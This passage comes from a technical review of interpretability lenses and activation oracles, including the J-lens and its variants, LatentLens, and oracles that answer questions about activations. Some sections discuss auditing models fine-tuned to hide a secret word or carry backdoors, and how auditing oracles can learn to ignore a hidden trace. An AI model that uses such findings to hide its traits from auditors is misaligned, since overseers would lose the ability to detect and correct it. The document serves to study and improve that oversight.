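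*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects to Yan and colleagues on the grounds that transformer activations are notoriously non-Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This weakens the claimed equivalence and so supports Nanda's position. The "basketball" example is non-Gaussian simply because the concept is rare.

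The other gap would remain even if every activation were normal. The late activation also depends on earlier positions, through attention. Let $c$ stand for what those positions hold, and suppose that the late activation is $y=Ah+Bc$. The derivative with respect to $h$ keeps $c$ fixed and equals $A$. Regressing $y$ on $h$ gives

$$W^*=A+B\operatorname{Cov}(c,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

If texts that mention basketball at the current position often mention Chicago earlier, and later layers retrieve "Chicago" from that earlier mention, the regression attributes "Chicago" to the current activation. This is omitted-variable bias, which the derivative avoids. That is a better argument for the J-lens than the size of the change.

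The choice of target positions may matter too. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its use of later positions, because a word like "basketball" is seldom the next word but often appears soon after. Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B make this less clear. They counted the layer-position combinations at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The ordinary J-lens averaged 18.7 per prompt, a version using only each position's effect on itself averaged 17.1, and one using only effects on later positions averaged 15.0. A regression fitted to the same later positions would help separate the benefit of using derivatives from the benefit of using later positions.

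### The error formula, corrected

Yan and colleagues also estimate how far the J-lens falls short of the true late activation. They add the error of the best affine map, $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2$, to the squared size of the gap between the two slopes:

$$\varepsilon_J^2=\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2+\|W^*-J\|_F^2$$

This adds quantities of different kinds. The affine map's error is an average squared distance between activations, while $\|W^*-J\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries of a matrix. To get a consistent formula, write $e$ for the residual of the best affine map, so that

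$$f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)]-J(h-\mu)=e+(W^*-J)(h-\mu)$$

Least squares leaves $e$ uncorrelated with $h$, so the cross term vanishes when we square and average:

$$\varepsilon_J^2=\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2+\operatorname{tr}\big[(W^*-J)\,\Sigma\,(W^*-J)^\top\big]$$

The two versions agree when $\Sigma$ is the identity, meaning all coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Real activations are far from this. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1 and 10,000, and $J$'s slope for each is off by 0.1, the squared matrix norm is 0.02, but the added output error is 100.01, almost all from the high-variance coordinate.

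Both formulas assume that the estimate includes the right constant, but the J-lens doesn't add one. Using $J_\ell h_\ell$ alone as the estimate adds $\|\mathbb{E}[f(h)]-J\mu\|^2$ to the error.

### Why early readouts are noise

Yan and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-8B, both the gap between the slopes and the nonlinear error shrink towards the target layer. They attribute noisy readouts in early layers to both. Early layers have more nonlinear layers ahead of them, which no single matrix can describe well, and the activations are not normally distributed, which moves the average derivative away from the best matrix. The corrected formula also implies noisy readouts in early layers, as long as the gap matters along directions in which activations vary a lot.

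However, the formula measures how well the lens predicts a late activation, so it can penalise a correct readout of "spider", as the KL divergence can. We therefore can't tell from a large error whether early layers are empty or merely unreadable, a question Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

Gurnee and colleagues do report a clue in the matrix itself. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the directions that the J-lens assigns to tokens all lie close to a subspace with few dimensions. Any matrix can be split into separate channels,

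$$J_\ell h=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot h)\,u_k$$

where each channel responds to the activation's component along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. If one channel is much stronger than the rest, $J_\ell h$ points along $u_1$ or directly away from it for almost any activation. Normalisation then restores it to full length, and the lens returns one of two fixed word lists with full confidence. A readout can thus be nearly blind to the input even without a constant term. A milder version may be behind a result in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, where decoding weight changes with the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers.

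Ostrow and colleagues explain which channels survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the strength of the lens's response as a product,

$$\|J_\ell v\|=\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the response in late activations, $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1. If a direction makes "red" likelier in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens can't see it, even if every individual response is large.

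Ostrow and colleagues checked this on four open models, using text that was not used to fit the lens. The lens's leading directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions, and all three factors fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. They also prove that a direction's strength in the lens is unrelated to how much activations vary along it. The J-lens therefore favours information that later layers use in the same way in nearly every context, so an early layer whose outputs serve different purposes in different contexts could look empty.

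### Directions that activations never take

A derivative describes the effect of a small step away from an activation, but most small steps lead to vectors that no text would produce. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each derivative into a tangent part, which covers steps towards nearby activations that the model could have, and a normal part, which covers steps off the surface on which activations lie.

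The model's behaviour on real activations determines the tangent part. In a simplified model where each activation is a sum of a few concepts, Mackey and colleagues show that this part maps a concept to a weighted average of the outputs with the concept present minus the outputs with it removed, which is close to what an auditor would want. The normal part can change without affecting the model's behaviour.

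A case that fits on paper shows how. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions, and the remaining layers compute $f$. For any $2\times2$ matrix $B$, define

$$g(h)=f(h)+\big(\|h\|^2-1\big)\,Bh$$

On the circle, $\|h\|^2=1$ and the added term vanishes, so $g$ and $f$ give the same output for every activation that occurs. But the derivative of the added term on the circle is $2Bhh^\top$, and $hh^\top$ averages to half the identity. The average derivative of $g$ is therefore $J+B$. Since $B$ was arbitrary, the J-lens can return nearly anything for a model whose outputs have not changed at all. A regression would be unaffected, because it uses only activations that occur and the outputs they lead to. (Stein's identity doesn't apply here, since it assumes that activations have a positive density everywhere.)

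The general theorem has the same limits as this example. It guarantees that a smooth function like $g$ exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one. It also does not apply to any direction that is tangent at every activation.

The normal part matters in practice. Mackey and colleagues expected the tangent part to carry most of the J-lens's signal, but in tests on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, lenses built from the tangent part alone did substantially worse. From the middle layers on, the tangent parts of different activations increasingly cancelled each other in the average, while the normal part remained highly informative. They estimated the tangent directions from neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary, so some steps they counted as normal may lead to activations that do occur.

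Mackey and colleagues think the normal part is informative because training favours simple functions, which tend to behave similarly just off the surface. That is plausible, and Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" shows that at least some J-lens directions affect real computations. But the J-lens reduces the shift across layers by relying on how later layers respond to inputs they never receive, so it also extrapolates.

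### Three attempts to clean up the average

Later variants still use a single matrix per layer but build it from different derivatives. Some rely more than others on labelled examples, which are prompts whose intermediate step is known in advance.

| Lens | What the matrix contains | Use of labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Average derivative over all pairs of positions | None in the fit |
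| J-lens with energy filtering | Average over the pairs with the largest derivatives | None in the fit, though researchers compared cut-offs on labelled tasks |
| R-lens | Average of a modified derivative | None in the fit, apart from a possible role in tuning one constant for some models |
| J++-lens | Weighted sum of modified derivatives, averaged within clusters | Labelled tasks determine the weights |

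**Energy filtering** comes from Yan and colleagues, who define the energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of its Jacobian. A small share of pairs holds most of the energy, so they drop the rest as noise. Keeping the top 20 percent of pairs raised their count of recovered concepts on Qwen3-8B from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the top 1 percent lowered it to 16.5. The gain was largest on multilingual prompts, and the count did not improve on questions that require two steps of factual recall (16.6 to 16.4). Naming concepts that aren't there does not lower the count.

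Yan and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but it fits only part of the theory. Stein's identity requires an average over the whole distribution of activations, so if the J-lens worked because it approximates a regression, throwing away 80 percent of the pairs should usually make it worse.

**The R-lens**, introduced in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changes the backward pass and leaves the model's outputs as they are. Its three rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it:

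- Normalisation divides an activation by its length. The backward pass treats that length as a constant.
- The activation function SiLU computes $z\,s(z)$, where $s(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. The backward pass uses $s(z)$ as the slope instead of the true derivative.
- Where a layer multiplies two signals, the backward pass gives each of them half the usual derivative, which avoids counting the product twice.

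The normalisation rule may matter most in early layers. Because of normalisation, making an activation longer doesn't change what the next layer computes from it. If an early activation contains little besides the vector for "sushi", adding slightly more "sushi" changes almost nothing in that computation, so the true derivative misses the content already there, which the rule restores.

These rules also change what the lens measures. The ratio $s(z)$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the function's graph, rather than the function's slope at that point. The R-lens therefore estimates how much of the output an activation accounts for, so Nanda's argument about tiny changes no longer applies to it.

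The results are better for larger models. The R-lens recovered known intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens on every model tested except the smallest of each type, and the gap was widest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens also produced far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers.

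The post concludes that early layers do hold readable content and that the J-lens misses it. As further evidence, it reports that on nearly every model, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate word reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction did. I find this persuasive evidence that the R-lens finds directions that matter, but less persuasive evidence that "Japan" is present at layer 2. The vector for "sushi" may simply overlap with the direction that the lens labels "Japan". Removing that direction would then damage the model's representation of the question, and accuracy would fall even if the model did not yet represent Japan. Removing the direction for an irrelevant associate such as "rice" would be a useful comparison.

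For some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, the fit multiplies the output of one always-active subnetwork by a constant and tries several values. If the choice of constant depends on scores for known intermediate concepts, it adds a small amount of supervision to the fit.

**The J++-lens**, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, brings supervision back openly. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the derivatives separately within each cluster, and combines the averages:

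$$J_\ell^{++}=\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The derivatives come from the same kind of modified backward pass that the R-lens uses. Labelled tasks determine the weights $w_{\ell,i}$. For example, one prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the weights should make the lens return "heart". A cluster with incoherent readouts gets a small or negative weight.

Eight numbers per layer can't store facts such as which organ pumps blood, so this lens can learn far less of the model's later computations than a tuned lens can. But negative weights subtract some contexts' derivatives, so the matrix is no longer an average effect on the output. Fitting to the labels also favours whatever makes this type of intermediate step visible, which may not help with other contents. In the backdoor experiments of *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the J++-lens ranked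 a word naming the hidden behaviour higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings when decoding weight changes, but its results were mixed when decoding differences in activations.

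## The case for decoders fitted to intermediate activations

All the translators described so far feed an output layer that was trained only on final-layer activations. It is more direct to train the decoder on intermediate activations. The decoder is then trained and used on the same layers, so the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can shrink almost to zero, and the builder can measure the decoder's errors on examples with known answers. Some researchers store a large collection of intermediate activations and look up the ones nearest to the activation they want to decode. Others fine-tune a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about intermediate activations.

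### Looking up similar activations

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, take the lookup approach, which requires no training. They run about three million short image captions through a language model and store activations for words in context, at eight layers. To read a new activation $h$, they compute its cosine similarity to every stored activation $r_j$,

$$s_j=\frac{h\cdot r_j}{\|h\|\,\|r_j\|}$$

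and return the words and captions behind the five highest scores. The logit lens does a similar search, but over the rows of the unembedding.

A LatentLens readout is easy to interpret because it identifies a stored activation similar to the one being read, such as the model's activation at "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The cosine similarities can also all be low, which shows that no stored activation is a close match. Softmax removes this kind of warning because its probabilities always sum to one.

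Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens for vision-language models, in which a small network called a connector turns patches of an image into vectors that a language model processes like words. They gave a GPT-5 judge the image, the marked patch and the top five words from each readout. The judge counted a readout as interpretable if at least one word fitted the patch or the rest of the image. Across 15 models, readouts were interpretable for 68 percent of patches with LatentLens and 24 percent with the logit lens.

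They also trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image-patch activations, for four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The table gives the percentage of interpretable patches, averaged over layers.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
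| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pairing and did worse on the other three. I suspect the reason is its training target. A tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction at each patch, but the connector's training penalised only errors in the caption that followed, so the prediction at a patch didn't have to name what the patch shows. With OLMo and CLIP, the tuned lens helped in early layers but lost 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31, where the logit lens was already doing well. The comparison is therefore good evidence against training a lens to match the model's output on images, but it doesn't rule out correcting the coordinates with an affine map.

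The 68 percent should also be compared with a baseline. The stored captions all describe pictures, so even a poor match tends to name something that pictures often contain. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the judge accepted about 38 percent of readouts, compared with 72 percent for the connector trained on captioning. The accepted words were the same few generic ones, such as "background". The judge accepted about 12 percent after only 100 steps of caption training. Most of LatentLens's lead would probably remain after correcting for this baseline, but Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content it names affects what the model does.

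LatentLens still has a shift across inputs, because it compares activations from images with activations from text. Image patches entering the language model often resembled text activations from layers 8 to 16 more than those from the earliest layers, so comparing them only with text activations from the matching layer would have worked badly. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that in three ready-made models, a few stored activations were the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the image showed. Standardising each coordinate separately for images and text removed these "hub neighbours", and 50 to 80 percent of patches were then interpretable at every layer. Both the problem and the fix resemble those for the logit lens's token bias.

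### Asking a language model about an activation

To build an activation oracle, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. The copy's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, they add the activation $h$ to the copy's own activation $r$ at a placeholder:

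$$r'=r+\|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The added vector always has the same length as $r$, so activations from different layers arrive at a consistent size. Karvonen and colleagues then fine-tune the copy on about a million examples, with activations from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the model:

- 600,000 examples ask for the text just before or after the activations.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, on matters such as sentiment and verb tense.
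- 64,000 concern the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

Karvonen and colleagues tested generalisation on seven further classification datasets, with 250 examples each and three questions per example. One dataset asks whether a headline is about China, another whether a text is in a given language. The oracle received a single activation from near the end of the text. The oracles did clearly better than untrained copies, which scored near chance. They also did well at depths of 33 and 66 percent, which their training had left out, but much worse at 0 and 10 percent. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that early layers hold less of the relevant information and also lie outside the oracle's training distribution. Fitting the decoder to intermediate layers has not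 settled whether early layers lack the information or the oracle cannot read it.

A harder test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

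### A new training distribution

An oracle has its own training distributions of activations, questions and answers, and it can fail outside any of them. The distribution of answers can cause errors even on familiar activations. Training rewards the oracle for giving high probability to the correct answer $a$, given the activation $h$ and a question $q$, so at best it learns $p(a\mid h,q)$. If the activation carries no information about the answer, this reduces to how common each answer is for that question, as with the calibrated but blind translator. Unlike that translator, which showed the rates, an oracle normally writes only the most common answer.

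In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked an oracle about a model's written reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems. A judge model rated 49.4 percent of 77 answers as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any problem. More specific answers were often invented. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by two hens.

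In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the system-prompt questions used in training. Many are about details that the activation probably doesn't contain, so training on them may teach the oracle to guess. Bauer and colleagues wrote new questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the text so far but plausibly answerable from the model's activations. They also trained on text that the model itself had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the injected vector.

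The oracles' hallucination score, where higher is better, rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. This score averages four tests, including one on predicting a hidden number, so it isn't the percentage of answers free of invention. A specificity score, where chance is zero, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. In a separate sweep, a stronger injection alone raised the hallucination score from 79 to 85 percent. How much the oracles invent therefore depends partly on a decoder setting unrelated to the model under study.

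Natural language autoencoders, the sentence-writing decoders whose claims Lek and colleagues checked, avoid the need for a correct answer to each question. One model writes an explanation $z$ of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. After some supervised practice, the writer's reward is

$$-\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the rebuilt activation and both vectors have length 1. Lek and colleagues retrained such decoders for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations carried more information specific to the text, but also more unsupported claims and more writing defects. The correlation between reconstruction and a combined index of these two faults was between 0.78 and 0.96.

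This can happen because the reward depends on whether an explanation helps the second model, and a false statement can help. If the writer tends to invent a full name whenever a text reveals someone's real name, the second model can learn to treat any such name as a sign of that kind of text. The invented names for Jonn Hart could have earned a reward this way.

### Text inversion

Even a correct answer from an oracle may reveal little about what the model computed. The oracle can reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then answer from the reconstruction, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion. If the right answer depends only on the text $x$, an ideal oracle would average over the texts that could have produced the activation:

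$$p(a\mid h,q)=\sum_x p(x\mid h)\,p(a\mid x,q)$$

The first factor corresponds to recovering the text and the second to answering the question, which the oracle does itself. On the spider prompt, an oracle that recovers "spins webs" can supply "spider" even at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. In about 60 percent of the examples in Karvonen and colleagues' training set, the oracle has to produce nearby text, which trains the first step directly.

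A method that only inverts activations into text can be very good at answering questions about that text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, by Zhao and colleagues, trains one model to reconstruct the text from an activation and has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction alone. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored 0.63 out of 1 on questions about the gist and 0.62 on details, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for an activation oracle trained on the same data. The margin may be inflated, because the model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards, and more than a third of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. Still, questions of this kind can't show that an oracle does more than recover the prompt. The advantage of the two-step method is that a reader can inspect the reconstruction before trusting the answer.

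Jakkli and colleagues tried to rule out text inversion by holding the nearby text fixed. They gave a model either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary fact, then inserted the same neutral phrase into its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received activations from that phrase only. When asked whether information was missing, it gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of 54 pairs. No independent check showed that activations over such a short phrase encode whether a fact is missing, so giving the same answer might have been right. But the oracle also wrongly reported missing information in 59 percent of the complete problems.

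Another test changed an earlier step of the reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason. The oracle's answer reflected the change in 8 of 15 cases, and each time it repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations it received.

The secret-word results are the best reply to this objection, because the text never contains the word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech repeated the test with four oracles and 20 words in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026). Without activations, no oracle could be right more than 5 percent of the time. With them, the oracles' most likely written answers were right 22 to 43 percent of the time.

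This may still be an unusually easy kind of content to detect. Jakkli and colleagues found oracles very sensitive to a fixed vector added to every activation, even when it was too weak to change the model's text visibly. They suspect that models fine-tuned for such tests contain something similar, and a single secret word could leave such a constant trace. Karvonen and colleagues' test with 100 fictional people is harder to explain this way, because the right answer depends on the name in the prompt. They fine-tuned models on each person's favourite food, sport and so on, then gave the oracle activations from "My name is" followed by a name. Accuracy was about 14 percent on open models, versus 5 percent for untrained copies, and reached 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles recover some facts that are not in the text, but not many.

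### Oracles that learn not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model an auditor suspects can make the oracle worse at detecting what the auditor is looking for. This happens even though such training removes the remaining shift between the activations the oracle trains on and those it reads. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. On copies that gave hints freely and had no other fine-tuning data, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word named it 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a copy hiding the same word named it 35 percent of the time.

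The drop from 94 to 71 percent is a general loss, and the further drop to 35 percent is specific to the word. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the moon oracle did the reverse.

The training set may explain this. Nearly all its activations contain a trace of the hidden word, but its questions are the standard ones, and the hidden word is almost never the answer. The oracle can therefore lower its training error by learning to ignore the trace. Bersia and Gaintseva's measurements inside the oracles fit this explanation. A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's late activations, although the output layer ranked that word low. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from only layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing it from any other range of layers.

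The study covers one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret. But an auditor could easily end up in this situation, because if a model acquired an unwanted trait early in training, there may be no clean version to train the oracle on.

### A wrong list and a wrong sentence

Readers can often tell when a list of tokens is a failed readout. For a sentence about shoulder surgery, the unmodified output layer returned "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", which have little to do with each other or with the text. Errors are harder to notice in an oracle's answer or a DecoderLens readout, because both are coherent whether or not the activation supports them. The "BANANA" answer is also partly right, since the problem did concern arrangements, and a reader who recognises that part has some reason to believe the rest.

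A sentence also makes more claims at once than a list of words. A list containing "Alice", "Bob", "lent" and "book" leaves open who lent the book to whom, while a sentence specifies it. A sentence is therefore more informative when it is right, but it can also be wrong in more ways. Krojer and colleagues had a related problem. When their judge model read whole captions, it found associations that might not exist, so they gave it only the matched words.

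A single written answer also hides the alternatives. In Torrielli and colleagues' test, many wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". When they instead scored each of the 20 candidate words, accuracy rose from 41 to 65 percent on Qwen3-8B and from 22 to 59 percent on Gemma-2-9B, so the written answers had left out information the oracle contained. Requesting a confidence rating didn't help on Gemma-2-9B, where the oracle output "100" almost every time. When Jakkli and colleagues prompted an oracle for the number a model was about to produce, it output "the number 10" for problems whose answers were −8369 and 138. They note that the right number might have ranked high among the alternatives, which a list would have revealed.

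Lists have a weakness too, because the reader has to connect the words. An auditor who finds "fake" and "leverage" near the top of a list may infer a story about deception that is no better supported than an oracle's sentence. But with a list, the auditor can see which part came from the activation and which part they added.

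## Should a readout match the final prediction or the present contents?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all rank the same vocabulary, so researchers can score their lists against each other. Gurnee and colleagues did this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the lenses' ranking depended on what the lists were supposed to match. The J-lens lists contained an intermediate step of the model's reasoning most often, and the tuned lens lists did so least often. But the tuned lens best matched the model's final output, while the J-lens usually matched it worst.

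### Six sets of prompts with a known middle step

For the first comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears neither in the text nor as the predicted next token. They chose single-token concepts and applied the lenses at one chosen position per prompt. The multihop prompts require several steps of recall, like the earlier question that goes through "Mars" to reach "red". In the poetry prompts, the model plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. For example, after "The soldier marched into the night,", the J-lens shows "fight" before the second line begins.

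A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts it recovers. Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, a concept whose best rank over all layers is $r$ adds about

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\log r}{\log K}\right)$$

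and the lens's score is the average over concepts. With $K=100$, first place earns 1, tenth place 0.5 and hundredth place nothing, so climbing from hundredth to tenth counts as much as climbing from tenth to first.

| Prompt set | J-lens's lead over the logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | Modest | Behind both |
| Association | Modest | Recovers almost nothing |
| Multilingual | Substantial | Behind both |
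| Order of operations | Substantial | Behind both |
| Poetry | Substantial | Recovers almost nothing |
| Typo | Substantial | Behind both |

The tuned lens scores near zero on the association and poetry prompts because it aims to match the final prediction. At the reading position, the next token is a period in the association prompts and a newline in the poetry prompts, so an ideal tuned lens would put nearly all the probability on a newline after the soldier's line. These two results are therefore weak evidence about whether its translator distorts the activation. The other four sets are better evidence against the tuned lens, because the next token there carries more information and the tuned lens still comes last.

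### The opposite ranking on next-token agreement

For the second comparison, Gurnee and colleagues measured each lens's KL divergence from the model's output at every layer, and how often the top tokens matched. The tuned lens did best at every depth and the J-lens mostly did worst. They regard the J-lens's low score as "a feature rather than a defect", because they did not build it to anticipate the output. That is fair, but a broken lens would also predict the output badly, so the low score can't count in the J-lens's favour.

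An example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows why next-token agreement is the wrong test for some purposes. A model received the instruction to think of a specific sport without saying its name, and wrote about "the heavy thud of a boot". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation at around 0.001. The instruction forbids the sport's name as output, so a score based on the next token would penalise the J-lens for showing it. (The paper picked this position because the readout there was strong, so it doesn't show how often this happens.)

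The two targets conflict less than the reversed ranking suggests. Suppose the model's final prediction gives "eight" a probability of 0.9 and "spider" almost none. Any readout that ranks "spider" level with or above "eight" has a KL divergence of at least 0.9 bits, with the minimum when each gets 0.45. But if the tenth most likely token in the final prediction has a probability of only 0.002, a readout can put "spider" in the top ten by giving it slightly more than that, which adds only about 0.003 bits of divergence. One readout could therefore match the output almost perfectly and still include the middle step in its top ten. The tuned lens's training doesn't favor such a readout, because moving "spider" up from thousandth place doesn't reduce the loss.

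The J-lens also targets something narrower than an activation's present contents. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against treating the lens's distribution as a next-token prediction and describes it as content the model could put into words later. Much of what an activation holds isn't in that form. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations by combining a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, and these combinations never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. In one test, a past-tense sentence shifted a separate measure of tense by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list.

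### Where in the model the choice matters

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another, numbering the layers from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 33, any two lenses almost never share a top token, and the J-lens's token directions are nearly perpendicular to those of the other two. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token. The choice of target therefore makes a practical difference mainly in the layers between.

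From about layer 38 to layer 58, the cosine between the J-lens's and the logit lens's directions rises from near zero to about 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely match. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of each direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other ($1-0.7^2=0.51$), which is enough to change the top tokens. The J-lens often shows steps in these layers that the logit lens doesn't. On the question about Mars, for example, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. At these depths, the two readouts differ mostly because the lenses use different coordinates.

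From about layer 62 to layer 92, the J-lens and the logit lens increasingly return the same tokens, while the tuned lens continues to differ from both. Coordinates are unlikely to explain this difference, because the J-lens corrects for them and the logit lens doesn't, yet the two return similar tokens. The difference most likely comes from what the tuned lens is trained to match.

### Ablating and swapping concepts

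A concept can appear in a readout without contributing to the computation, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited activations and ran the rest of the model. They ablated a concept by removing the activation's component along a lens's direction for that word. On multihop prompts, ablating J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each direction the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts:

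$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\operatorname{swap}(c)-c\big)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two words' directions, and the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ recovers the two amounts $c$ from the activation $h$. The swap leaves the part of $h$ perpendicular to both directions unchanged. On all three models tested, swapping J-lens directions flipped the answer substantially more often than swapping the other lenses' directions. On 50 two-step factual questions, J-lens swaps put the matching new answer first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

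The swap is better evidence than the ablation because it should produce a particular answer. It could still work for the wrong reason if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. If the intermediate swap worked only because of this overlap, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier.

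Causal tests have a target too, however, and changing it can reverse the ranking again. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, edited single activations in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. They tried two ways to make the model answer "Tokyo" when asked for the capital of France:

- **Pushing the output.** They added a direction for "Tokyo" at the last token. With the logit lens's direction, pushes of this kind succeeded on at least 90 percent of items from layer 7 onward. With the J-lens's direction, they reached that rate only at layer 28.
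- **Swapping the input.** They replaced "France" with "Japan" at the word "France" and let the model work out the capital. At layer 20, the J-lens's directions succeeded on 73 percent of pairs and the logit lens's on 2 percent.

A logit lens direction represents a word the model is about to output, while a J-lens direction represents a word that later positions can use. Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediate concepts, an edit that suits the J-lens. Their causal results support using the J-lens to study intermediate steps, but do not show that its directions are more causal than the logit lens's for every purpose.

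### Long words and lucky hits

All six prompt sets use single-token concepts that the researchers chose in advance. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues used 126 questions whose middle step was a word of one to four tokens, and the J-lens's success fell sharply as the word got longer. For "photosynthesis", it recovered only the fragment "phot".

They also built a "template lens" for longer words, which averages activations from passages that stop just before a given word would appear. It worked about equally well across word lengths. But it is fitted to what the model is about to say, and in early layers it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. This suggests that the skipping comes from fitting a lens to the model's upcoming output, more than from any other detail of the tuned lens's training.

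Counting a hit at any layer also favours a lens whose lists change from layer to layer. Suppose a plausible but wrong word has a 5 percent chance of entering the top ten at each of 25 layers. If the layers were independent, it would appear at least once with probability

$$1-0.95^{25}\approx 0.72$$

Neighbouring layers give similar readouts, so the real figure is lower. Even so, a lens that outputs "red" at every layer from 38 onward has fewer chances of a lucky hit than one that keeps outputting new words.

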